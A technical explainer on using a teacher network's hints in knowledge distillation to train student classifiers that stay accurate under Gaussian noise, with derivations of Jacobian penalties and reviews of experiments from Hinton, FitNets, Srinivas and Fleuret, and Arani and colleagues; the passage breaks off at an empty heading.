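# Teacher hints as a regulariser for training networks that stay accurate under random noise

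## What a teacher's hint is and what stability under noise means

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, with the help of another, the teacher, that has already learned the task. Engineers mostly use it to shrink models, by training a student small enough for a phone to reproduce a large teacher's behaviour. It can also be used to train a student to tolerate random noise. If the student receives an image with noise added while the teacher receives the clean original, a penalty on disagreement between the two pushes the student towards the teacher's answer. Researchers tried many versions of this between 2014 and 2022, which differ in what the student copies from the teacher and in which network receives the noise. For all of them, it matters in practice whether the teacher is worth having, since training on noisy images with the correct labels already makes a network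 less sensitive to noise without one.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. The last layer produces one score per class (researchers also call the scores logits), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into probabilities:

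$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the classes cat, dog and truck have scores 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02; at temperature 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Raising the temperature moves probability from the top class to the others, but it never changes the prediction because the classes stay in the same order.

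Training means adjusting the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $H(y,p)=-\sum_i y_i\log p_i$. Here $y$ puts all its probability on the correct class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that class. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.14 if it shows a dog.

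A network with millions of weights can reduce this loss close to zero on its training images and still do badly on new ones. A regularisation term is added to the loss to favour some solutions over others for reasons beyond fitting the labels. The standard example is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours smaller weights among networks that fit the data about equally well.

### The plain distillation loss

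Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form. Their starting point was that a trained network's wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has a small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far greater one than of passing for a carrot, and a label that reads "BMW" contains none of this. The difficulty is that a confident teacher puts these probabilities at values like $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, where they hardly affect the cross-entropy. Raising the temperature in both networks brings them into range. With $s(x)$ for the student's probabilities, $t(x)$ for the teacher's, and a superscript $\tau$ for probabilities at a raised temperature, the plain distillation loss is

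$$L_{\text{distil}} = H\big(y,\,s(x)\big)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,H\big(t^{\tau}(x),\,s^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the hint weight. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a weighted average of the two terms, which is equivalent up to an overall scale. They generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

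The factor $\tau^2$ looks odd but does a simple job. The derivative of the softened cross-entropy with respect to the student's score $z_i$ is $(s_i^{\tau}-t_i^{\tau})/\tau$. At high temperature the difference in brackets also shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, and if the scores for each input average zero, the derivative is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N\tau^2}\,(z_i-v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's score. Without the correction, going from temperature 10 to temperature 20 would cut the teacher's pull to about a quarter, and anyone tuning the temperature would be retuning the hint weight by accident. The approximation also shows that distillation at high temperature amounts to matching the raw scores by least squares. At lower temperatures the loss largely ignores very negative scores, which can help a student too small to copy everything. With 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers,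 all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for Hinton and colleagues; with 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better.

In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 800 units and no regularisation made 146 errors on the test set. A student network of the same size made 74 when its only regulariser was the teacher's softened outputs, at temperature 20. The teacher, which was larger, made 67. The researchers had trained the teacher with dropout (randomly switching off units) and on digits shifted by up to two pixels, whereas the student's training digits were not shifted. The student apparently acquired some of what the teacher gained from the shifted images, but it is hard to tell how much, because dropout also improved the teacher and the test digits had no added distortion.

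Part of the benefit of an output hint may also be unrelated to what the teacher has learned. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing, an old regulariser that moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others, is equivalent to distillation from an uninformative teacher that gives every class equal probability on every input. When a student trained with hints outperforms one trained normally, softer targets alone may therefore explain the gain.

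### The word "hint"

The technical use of "hint" goes back to *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990), by Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology, and originally did not involve a teacher. In *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992), Abu-Mostafa defined a hint as a property that the designer knows the target function has, where the target function is the ideal rule from inputs to answers. For example, the fact that a digit shifted sideways is still the same digit is an invariance hint. He stressed in his review *Hints* (1995) that such knowledge comes from outside the training examples. Each hint gets its own error measure $E_m$, and training minimises a weighted sum $\sum_m \alpha_m E_m$ in which the labelled examples count as one more hint. He warned that the choice of weights is usually crucial, which is still true.

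In *How Hints Affect Learning*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, Abu-Mostafa contrasted hints with regularisation. Regularisation restricts the network without regard to known facts, so it may rule out the right answer. A true hint cannot do this, because the target function satisfies the hint by definition. By this criterion, a teacher's hint is a regulariser rather than a true hint, because the teacher makes mistakes and a student that matched it perfectly would make them too.

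The meaning of "hint" shifted towards hidden layers through what Abu-Mostafa called catalytic hints, where the network must also output an intermediate feature that is useful for the main task. In 1994, Caruana's *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* extended the idea to tasks more loosely related to the main one. He trained a network to steer on simulated road images and had it also predict eight other things, such as the position of the road's centre. Its steering error was 0.058, against 0.069 for the best network trained on steering alone. The extra outputs helped by changing the hidden layer that all the tasks shared.

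A person still had to choose the features. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, removed that requirement by taking the targets from a trained network: for them a hint is the output of one of the teacher's hidden layers, which a hidden layer of the student learns to predict before ordinary distillation begins. They called hints "a form of regularization" and cautioned that a badly chosen pair of layers could over-regularise the student, which fits Abu-Mostafa's criterion rather well. They kept the word for hidden layers. In the wider sense a hint is any teacher signal whose mismatch adds to the student's loss, so that there are output hints, taken from scores or probabilities, and hidden-layer hints, taken from activations. (The word has since moved again: in *Hint Tuning* (2026) a hint is a piece of reasoning supplied to a language model.)

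### The objective with noise

Let $\delta$ be random noise, with each of its values drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.1$ shifts a typical pixel value by about 25 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Almost every method of training a student on noisy inputs with a teacher minimises some version of

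$$L = H\big(y,\,s(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x')\big)$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the signals to match, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $x'$ is the teacher's input. If $x'=x$, the teacher receives the clean image and the hint is a clean-to-noisy hint, which penalises the student for reacting to the noise. If $x'=x+\delta$, both networks receive the same noisy image and the hint is a shared-noise hint, which penalises the student for reacting differently from the teacher. If the teacher reacts badly to noise, a shared-noise hint therefore trains the student to do the same.

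The formula doesn't specify which signal to match, and the choice of $D$ depends on that signal. Squared distance is common for activations, and cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler divergence for probabilities. With the teacher's probabilities as the first argument, the divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so training is the same with either. *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2019) puts the student's probabilities first, which gives a different function that most heavily penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none.

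The hint weight is also a free choice, and it can change during training. Romero and colleagues lowered the weight on the teacher's outputs linearly, whereas Arani and colleagues held it at 0.9, with 0.1 on the labels, at temperature 4. Training can stop after a fixed schedule, which is simple, or at the best validation score. The second option requires deciding whether to add noise to the validation images, which can change which network is selected.

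### Accuracy and stability

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when noise is added. A network that labels every image "cat" has a flip rate of zero, but with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten. Such a network also satisfies Abu-Mostafa's invariance hint. For a network $g$ and a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that should get the same answer, the hint's error is $(g(x)-g(x'))^2$, which is zero for any constant $g$, so the hint is only useful alongside labelled examples. A constant network can't reach zero error on a clean-to-noisy hint, because the teacher's outputs for a dog and a cat differ and a student that gives one output for both can't match them.

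Clean accuracy and noisy accuracy, the shares of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without and with noise, do not determine stability either. Suppose one network is right on 95% of clean images and 80% of noisy ones, while another is right on 80% of both and never changes its answer. Their noisy accuracy is equal, but at least 15% of the first network's predictions flip. The share could be higher, because predictions can also flip from wrong to right or from one wrong class to another. Noisy accuracy differs from clean accuracy by at most the flip rate, so a low flip rate keeps the two close, whether clean accuracy is high or low. For corrupted images, Arani and colleagues use a measure between accuracy and flip rate, which is accuracy on only those images whose clean versions the network got right.

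Papers also use the word "noise" for several problems, and stability under random noise implies little about resistance to adversarial perturbations or wrong labels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to cause an error, usually by following the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. It is harmful because of its direction rather than its size. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from one of ten classes) has 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.05$ has a typical length of $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$, while an attack that may move each value by at most 0.031 has a length of at most 1.7. Yet a network that Arani and colleagues trained on noise at $\sigma=0.05$ was right on 92.14% of clean test images and on 0.38% under such an attack. Wrong labels are a separate problem, in which the image is fine but the target $y$ is false.

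### Four training runs

If a student trained with noise and a teacher does better on noisy images than an ordinary network, the training noise alone may explain the improvement. Isolating the hint's effect requires four runs with the same student architecture and data: ordinary training, noise augmentation (noisy inputs and true labels), plain distillation, and noise with a teacher. The hint's contribution under noise is the gap between noise with a teacher and noise augmentation. Comparing that gap with the one between plain distillation and ordinary training shows whether the hint helps with noise in particular or just makes a better classifier.

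Arani and colleagues report clean accuracy for all four. Their student has 0.7 million weights and their teacher has 2.2 million, and they use five random seeds per run. SVHN is a set of house-number digits cut from street photographs.

| Run | Noise in training | Teacher | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | SVHN, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | no | 93.95% | 96.14% |
| Noise augmentation | σ = 0.1 | no | 89.09% | 95.55% |
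| Plain distillation | none | yes | 94.28% | 96.80% |
| Clean-to-noisy hint | σ = 0.1 | yes | 89.88% | 96.01% |

On CIFAR-10, training with noise lowers clean accuracy by 4.86 points, and the teacher's hint recovers 0.79 of them, about a sixth. Without noise the hint adds 0.33 points, so on this dataset it does seem to help more when the student's inputs are noisy. On SVHN it helps less with noise (0.46 points) than without (0.66). Accuracy varies between seeds by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points and the two datasets disagree, so these results are weak evidence for a benefit specific to noise. The test images are also clean, so the results show how much accuracy is lost by training with noise, but not how often noise changes each network's answer.

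The loss also introduces a confound. The runs with a teacher put only a tenth of the weight on the true labels, while noise augmentation puts all of it there. The two noisy runs therefore differ both in how soft their targets are and in whether a teacher supplied them. Training on noisy images with label smoothing instead of a teacher would separate these two effects.

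## Why matching a teacher can reduce sensitivity to noise

For squared error and small Gaussian noise, we can calculate separately how the noise and the teacher affect training. If the teacher receives clean inputs, the penalty for sensitivity to noise comes entirely from the noise, and noise augmentation alone applies the same penalty. The teacher can then help only by supplying better targets than the labels. How much this helps depends mainly on how much data the student has and how accurate the teacher's probabilities are.

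### A teacher that sees clean inputs

Suppose the student has to match the teacher's scores, and take a single training input $x$. For small noise $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives the student's $i$-th score as

$$S_i(x+\delta)\approx S_i(x)+\sum_j\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x_j}\,\delta_j+\frac12\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^2 S_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\,\delta_j\delta_k$$

The first derivatives of all the scores make up the student's Jacobian, $J_S(x)$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns, one per pixel value. To get the expected loss, subtract the teacher's score $T_i(x)$, square the result, sum over the classes and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\delta_j$ average to zero because the noise has mean zero. Products $\delta_j\delta_k$ average to $\sigma^2$ if $j=k$ and to zero otherwise, because the noise values are independent. This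 leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S(x+\delta)-T(x)\|^2=\|S(x)-T(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_S(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\sum_i\big(S_i(x)-T_i(x)\big)\nabla^2S_i(x)+O(\sigma^4)$$

where $\|J_S\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian and $\nabla^2S_i$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $S_i$ with respect to each input value. The clean mismatch, $\|S(x)-T(x)\|^2$, is what plain distillation with squared error minimises. The Jacobian penalty, $\sigma^2\|J_S\|^2$, grows with the steepness of the student's scores around $x$, so reducing it makes the scores less sensitive to noise (though not necessarily the predictions, since dividing every score by ten also shrinks the Jacobian and changes no prediction). The curvature term is zero wherever student and teacher agree on the clean input.

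Bishop derived this expansion for ordinary training targets in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) and credited an earlier version to Webb. Tikhonov regularisation favours smoother functions by adding a penalty on the function's derivatives to the error. Replacing Bishop's target with $T(x)$ gives the formula for a hint. The teacher does not appear in the Jacobian penalty, so noise augmentation with squared error penalises the student's Jacobian in exactly the same way as the hint does.

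Bishop also argued that one can drop the curvature term, because training brings the student to within order $\sigma^2$ of the average target and the term already has a factor of $\sigma^2$, so it is only of order $\sigma^4$ at the minimum. The term is that small, but dropping it still moves the minimum. If the student's output rises by a small amount $\epsilon$ above the teacher's, the term changes by $\sigma^2\epsilon\nabla^2S$, which is comparable to the change in the Jacobian penalty. For example, take $T(x)=x^2$ with normally distributed inputs of variance 1. The best student under noise is approximately $(1-2\sigma^2)x^2+\sigma^2$, whereas minimising the clean mismatch plus the Jacobian penalty gives approximately $(1-2\sigma^2)x^2+2\sigma^2$. Both flatten the curve equally, but the second puts it about $\sigma^2$ higher. (Bishop's printed formula also has half the correct coefficient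 on the curvature term.) The Jacobian penalty is therefore a good guide to the effect of noise, but it replaces the noise exactly only when the functions are linear.

With cross-entropy the penalty also depends on how confident the student is. For two classes, with student probability $s$ and score $a$, Bishop's result becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,s(1-s)\,\|\nabla a\|^2$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 at $s=0.5$ but about 0.01 at $s=0.99$, so the pressure to flatten the scores almost disappears once the student is confident. If the teacher's target is 0.9 instead of 1, the factor stays near 0.09. An output hint could therefore strengthen the effect of the noise, but label smoothing would do the same without a teacher.

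### A teacher that sees the same noise

With a shared-noise hint, the same steps apply to the difference $S-T$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S(x+\delta)-T(x+\delta)\|^2=\|S(x)-T(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\sum_i(S_i-T_i)\,\nabla^2(S_i-T_i)+O(\sigma^4)$$

*Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) derives this result without the curvature term. Omitting it matters little here, because a student identical to the teacher has zero loss at any noise level. The penalty now applies to the difference between the two Jacobians, so the student copies the teacher's sensitivity, whether high or low.

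### A linear example

The difference is easy to see with one input and one weight. Let the teacher be $T(x)=x$ and the student $S(x)=wx$, with inputs of mean zero and variance 1 and noise at $\sigma=0.5$. Second derivatives are zero, so the expansion is exact. The clean-to-noisy hint has expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(w(x+\delta)-x\big)^2=(w-1)^2+0.25\,w^2$$

which is smallest at $w=1/1.25=0.8$. The shared-noise hint has expected loss $1.25\,(w-1)^2$, which is smallest at $w=1$. The table measures each student against the teacher's output on the clean input.

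| Hint | Learned weight | Squared error on noisy inputs | Squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-to-noisy | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Shared-noise | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The clean-to-noisy hint reduces the error under noise by a fifth but loses some accuracy on clean inputs, while the shared-noise hint reproduces the teacher, including its sensitivity to noise. A student trained on noisy inputs with the labels $y=x$ minimises the same loss as the clean-to-noisy hint and also reaches $w=0.8$, so the improvement over $w=1$ is entirely due to the noise in the training inputs.

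### The experiments on Jacobian penalties

Srinivas and Fleuret tested both kinds of penalty, in separate experiments, by computing derivatives directly instead of adding noise. Their Jacobian-matching experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training photographs in each of 100 classes. The teacher was a nine-layer convolutional network trained on all the training images, with a test accuracy of 64.78%. The students had four layers and were trained on between 1 and 500 images per class. Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so they matched only the derivatives of the correct class's score. They found that squared error was easier to tune than cross-entropy and gave much higher accuracy. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

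| Images per class | Labels only | Labels and teacher's scores | Labels, scores and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.69% | 12.13% | 13.78% |
| 5 | 13.90% | 26.97% | 33.39% |
| 10 | 20.03% | 33.92% | 39.55% |
| 50 | 37.60% | 46.47% | 49.49% |
| 100 | 44.92% | 50.92% | 52.43% |
| 500 | 54.28% | 56.65% | 54.57% |

With five images per class, matching the teacher's Jacobian as well as its scores raises the student's accuracy by 6.4 points over matching the scores alone. With the full dataset, it lowers accuracy by 2.1 points. A few data points barely constrain how the student behaves between them, so knowing the teacher's slope at each point helps a great deal. A large dataset already determines most of that behaviour, which explains why the gain shrinks but not why accuracy falls. Perhaps a four-layer student can't fit a nine-layer teacher's scores and slopes at once. Srinivas and Fleuret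 didn't test these students on noisy images, so the experiment is about learning from little data rather than sensitivity to noise.

In their noise experiment, they trained nine-layer networks on the CIFAR-100 labels without a teacher, penalising the size of the network's own Jacobian. They then added Gaussian noise to the normalised test images (so $\sigma$ is not on the 0-to-1 pixel scale). The unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 64.78% on clean images to 17.69% at $\sigma=0.4$. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell from 61.37% to 44.96%. Weight decay and dropout gave the best clean accuracy, nearly 67%, but only about 14% and 16% at $\sigma=0.4$. This is good evidence that a smaller Jacobian protects against random noise and that ordinary regularisers don't, but it gives no reason to think that a teacher is necessary.

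### How far the small-noise result carries

The derivation assumes that $\sigma$ is small. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the remaining error is exactly zero for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). This holds only if the noise doesn't carry the input over a kink into another linear piece, and Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some of it always will. *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) adds that the single-$\delta$ terms don't cancel exactly within one training batch, though what remains shrinks as the batch grows. In its experiments on small pictures of clothing, kinks did not change the qualitative results.

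Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, avoid the small-noise assumption by studying a simpler model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. With many noisy copies of each input, training becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a modified activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared weights. Their proof relies on a conjecture they checked only by simulation, but the result suggests that the smoothing effect of noise is not an artefact of the small-noise expansion.

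In experiments by Levi and colleagues, networks trained on noisy images did well at the noise level used in training but noticeably worse on clean images. The linear student also does worse on clean inputs when its weight drops to 0.8.

Another objection is that Gaussian noise is an inefficient way to match Jacobians. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* treats adding noise and matching Jacobians directly as equivalent on average, but each noisy copy of an image probes only one random direction out of thousands. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so most random directions lead away from them and the student learns little about the teacher from those directions. It proposes using the teacher's derivatives to choose directions instead. This criticism is fair if the aim is to reproduce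 the teacher's behaviour on natural images, but weaker if the aim is stability under Gaussian noise, because test noise will point in the same kinds of directions.

### What the teacher adds with unlimited data

In the linear example, labels did as well as the teacher because they were perfect. With unlimited data, imperfect labels would do just as well. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image $u$. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best output for $u$ is the average of their targets, weighted by how likely each image is. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the result as the original target function blurred by the noise distribution. This blurring happens whether the targets come from labels or a teacher.

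Let $p^*(x)$ be the true class probabilities for a clean image, meaning how often images exactly like $x$ have each label, and let $t(x)$ be the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1. The best outputs are then

$$\text{labels: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x+\delta=u\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x)\mid x+\delta=u\,]\qquad\qquad\text{hint: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,t(x)\mid x+\delta=u\,]$$

The equality for labels holds because the noise is independent of the label once the clean image is known. If the teacher's probabilities are the true ones, the two outputs are identical. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove the corresponding result for clean inputs and a student flexible enough to represent $p^*$. A direct calculation extends it to noisy inputs and to any student. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so replacing each label with its average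 given $x$ leaves the expected loss unchanged for every setting of the weights. For squared error, the expected loss changes only by a constant. With enough data, a perfect teacher therefore can't lead even a small student to a better solution than the labels would.

An imperfect teacher shifts the best output for a noisy image $u$ by the average of $t(x)-p^*(x)$ over the clean images $x$ that could have produced $u$. Errors that differ in sign between images partly cancel in this average, but systematic errors, such as assigning too much probability to "truck" for every car, remain even with more data. With a shared-noise hint, the best output is $t(u)$, the teacher's output for the noisy image, so there is no averaging to cancel errors.

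### What the teacher adds with limited data

With limited data, a hint can help by making the targets less variable. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, prove for clean inputs that replacing labels by true class probabilities never increases the variance of the training loss at a given setting of the student. It lowers the variance unless every label is already certain given its image or the student's loss is the same for every possible label. For noisy inputs, the variance of a label splits into two parts:

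$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)\mid u\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(p^*(x)\mid u\big)$$

A perfect clean-to-noisy hint removes the expected variance of $y$ given $x$, which comes from ambiguous or unreliable labels, but not the variance of $p^*(x)$, which comes from not knowing which clean image lies behind the noise. So this argument gives no reason to expect a teacher to help more with noisy inputs than with clean ones. The mixed results of Arani and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are at least compatible with that.

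To see the size of the effect in the linear example, suppose the inputs are normally distributed and each label equals $x$ plus an independent error of variance 1. The student fits its weight by least squares to one noisy copy of each input. The table shows how far the expected squared error on noisy inputs exceeds the minimum of 0.20 when the student trains with labels, with the perfect teacher, and with a teacher whose slope is 10% too steep.

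| Training examples | Labels | Teacher $T(x)=x$ | Teacher $T(x)=1.1x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.0122 | 0.0020 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.0082 |

With 30 examples, even the wrong teacher is much better than labels. It loses this advantage at about 120 examples because its error never falls below 0.008, however much data the student sees. Menon and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for classifiers, in which one part shrinks as the data grow and another depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones.

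A shared-noise hint can do better than any of these if the teacher has learned to handle noise. A teacher with slope 0.8 that receives the student's noisy input gives exactly the best output as its target, so one example is enough to fit the weight. This also removes the variance that a clean-to-noisy hint leaves. However, someone must first train such a teacher on noisy data.

Less variable targets may help only a little on photographs. Menon and colleagues compared true probabilities with labels on two heavily overlapping clouds of points, where even the best possible rule is right only about 79% of the time. True probabilities clearly beat labels, mostly when the student had few examples. But most CIFAR-10 images have one obviously correct label, so their true probabilities are close to 0 and 1, and a perfect teacher would give almost the same targets as the labels. If a real teacher helps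 on such data, it is probably for another reason, such as the regularising effect of softer targets.

The most accurate teacher does not always produce the best student. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained teachers with between 8 and 56 layers and distilled each into an eight-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probability estimates on the test set got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) repeats what is still the standard explanation, that the best teacher is the one with the best probabilities, which need not be the most accurate one.

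### Easier optimisation

Finally, a hint may make good weights easier to reach. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. With labels, individual examples pull the weights in different directions even at the best solution, so the weights keep moving around it. Morad and colleagues prove that this movement shrinks to zero when the targets are the true probabilities, because each example's pull is then zero at the optimum. Their proof assumes clean inputs. With a clean-to-noisy hint, the targets for a given noisy image still vary, so some movement remains even with a perfect teacher.

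For an imperfect teacher, Morad and colleagues find that the movement grows with the variance of the teacher's errors, which they model as random with mean zero. This assumption is optimistic, since a trained network makes the same mistake every time it sees the same image. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) shows that a teacher can also bias the average direction of the updates, in which case the noise in training falls only partly. Removing this bias allows the noise to disappear completely, at least in the setting the paper analyses.

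Morad and colleagues compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones on CIFAR-100. Bayesian teachers average the predictions of many randomly varied versions of a network, which usually gives better probabilities. In the pair with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its student was 4.27 points more accurate than the ordinary teacher's student (73.63% against 69.36%). A less computationally demanding Bayesian conversion of the ordinary teacher lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.58 points but still raised the student's by 3.16 points. These results support the view that a teacher's accuracy matters less than how good its probabilities are. The students were trained and tested on clean images, so the experiments do not show whether the advantage persists under noise.

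The argument about unlimited data does not cover hidden-layer hints, because labels provide no target for a hidden layer. Adding such a hint therefore changes the expected loss, even when the teacher is perfect, and could lead the student to useful features that it would struggle to find from labels alone. The final solution may still be the same, however. *Student-Teacher Learning from Clean Inputs to Noisy Inputs* (Hong, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, two-layer linear networks trained to zero loss reach the same or nearly the same solution with or without the hint.

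## Training on clean inputs only: what hints do and do not protect

The simplest way to use a teacher is to train the student only on clean images and hope it copes with noise later. The loss then contains no noise $\delta$, so it no longer penalises the student's Jacobian. The student only has to agree with the teacher on clean training images, and that agreement may be a poor predictor of how it reacts to noise.

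Suppose every clean image consists of two pixels of equal brightness, $x_1=x_2$, and the teacher averages them, $T=(x_1+x_2)/2$. The students $S=x_1$ and $S=3x_1-2x_2$ both match the teacher exactly on every clean image. If each pixel then receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the teacher's output has variance $\sigma^2/2$, the first student's has $\sigma^2$, and the second student's has $13\sigma^2$. On clean images, both students have the same distillation loss as a student that averages the pixels, however many images there are. Hidden-layer hints have the same weakness if they compare activations only on clean images. Weight decay would favour the averaging student here, because it has the smallest sum of squared weights, but it did little for the deep networks of Srinivas and Fleuret, whose accuracy still collapsed under noise.

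### The FitNets procedure

The best-known hidden-layer hint comes from FitNets, which did not involve noise. Romero and colleagues wanted to train students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers, which was difficult in 2014. On CIFAR-10, their teacher had five layers and about 9 million weights, and their largest student had 19 layers and about 2.5 million weights.

The first step is to choose a hint layer, which is a hidden layer of the teacher, and a guided layer, which is the hidden layer of the student that learns to predict it. Romero and colleagues chose both from near the middle of their networks, with the student's 11th layer learning from the teacher's 2nd. A guided layer closer to the output leaves the student less freedom and makes over-regularisation more likely.

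The two layers usually differ in size, so the student needs a regressor $r$, an extra layer that converts guided activations into the shape of the hint. With $u(x)$ for the teacher's activations at the hint layer and $v(x)$ for the student's at the guided layer, the hint loss is

$$L_{\text{hint}}=\tfrac12\,\big\|u(x)-r(v(x))\big\|^2$$

A regressor that connects every guided activation to every hint activation can be larger than the student. If the guided layer has 10×10 positions and the hint layer has 8×8, each with 100 channels, the regressor needs 64 million weights. Romero and colleagues instead used a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. A 3×3 convolution turns 10×10 positions into 8×8 and needs 90,000 weights.

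Training has two stages. The first uses the hint loss to train the regressor and the student's layers up to the guided layer. The second drops the regressor and the hint loss and trains the whole student by plain distillation at temperature 3. The weight on matching the teacher's softened outputs falls from 4 to 1 over 500 epochs (passes through the training set). On CIFAR-10, each stage ended after 100 epochs without improvement in validation error, or after 500 epochs at most.

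The hidden-layer hint therefore only sets the weights from which distillation starts, and nothing in the second stage keeps the guided layer close to the teacher's activations. Still, this starting point made it possible to train deeper networks. With a limit of 30 million multiplications per image, Romero and colleagues could not train networks of more than five convolutional layers on labels alone, while plain distillation worked up to seven layers and hints up to 13. On MNIST, the same student had an error rate of 1.9% when trained on labels, 0.65% with plain distillation and 0.51% with hints.

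This advantage largely disappears with architectures that are easier to train. Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression*, trained eight students on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each. The largest, a 40-layer network, reached 95.01% accuracy without a teacher, 95.12% with plain distillation and 95.10% with FitNets. Across all eight students, the average accuracies of FitNets and plain distillation differed by at most 0.09 points. Sarfraz and colleagues attribute the similarity to the second stage, which is the same in both methods.

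### A confidence margin and a gradient match

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Student Network Learning*, tried to make a student withstand noise without showing it any. They kept the clean training images and added two terms to the distillation loss. Let $s_y(x)$ and $t_y(x)$ be the probabilities that student and teacher give to the correct class $y$. For one training image, the full loss is

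$$\begin{aligned}L={}&H\big(y,s(x)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(t^{\tau}(x),s^{\tau}(x)\big)\\&+C_1\,\big\|\nabla s_y^{\tau}(x)-\nabla t_y^{\tau}(x)\big\|^2+C_2\,\max\big(0,\;\gamma+t_y(x)-s_y(x)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first line is plain distillation, without the factor $\tau^2$. The gradients in the second line are derivatives with respect to the pixel values, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ weight the two new terms.

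The last term penalises the student unless its probability for the correct class, $s_y$, exceeds the teacher's by at least a margin $\gamma$. If the teacher's probability is above $1-\gamma$, the student can't reach that margin, and the term keeps pushing $s_y$ towards 1, much as the label loss does. The term also works against the distillation loss, which is smallest when student and teacher agree.

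The margin may also make the student's probabilities less trustworthy. Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, found that plain distillation on CIFAR-100 left a student poorly calibrated: its confidence did not match its accuracy. In Medina, Honeine and colleagues' *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), for three out of four teachers, the confidence of plainly distilled students exceeded their accuracy by an average of 3.5 to 6 points. A student that has to exceed its teacher's confidence would probably be worse calibrated.

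The gradient term is a form of Jacobian matching restricted to the correct class, and it addresses the problem in the two-pixel example. The teacher's gradient there is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the two noise-sensitive students have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(3,-2)$, so the term penalises both. However, a student that matches the teacher's gradient exactly is just as sensitive to small noise as the teacher.

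### The theorem behind the loss

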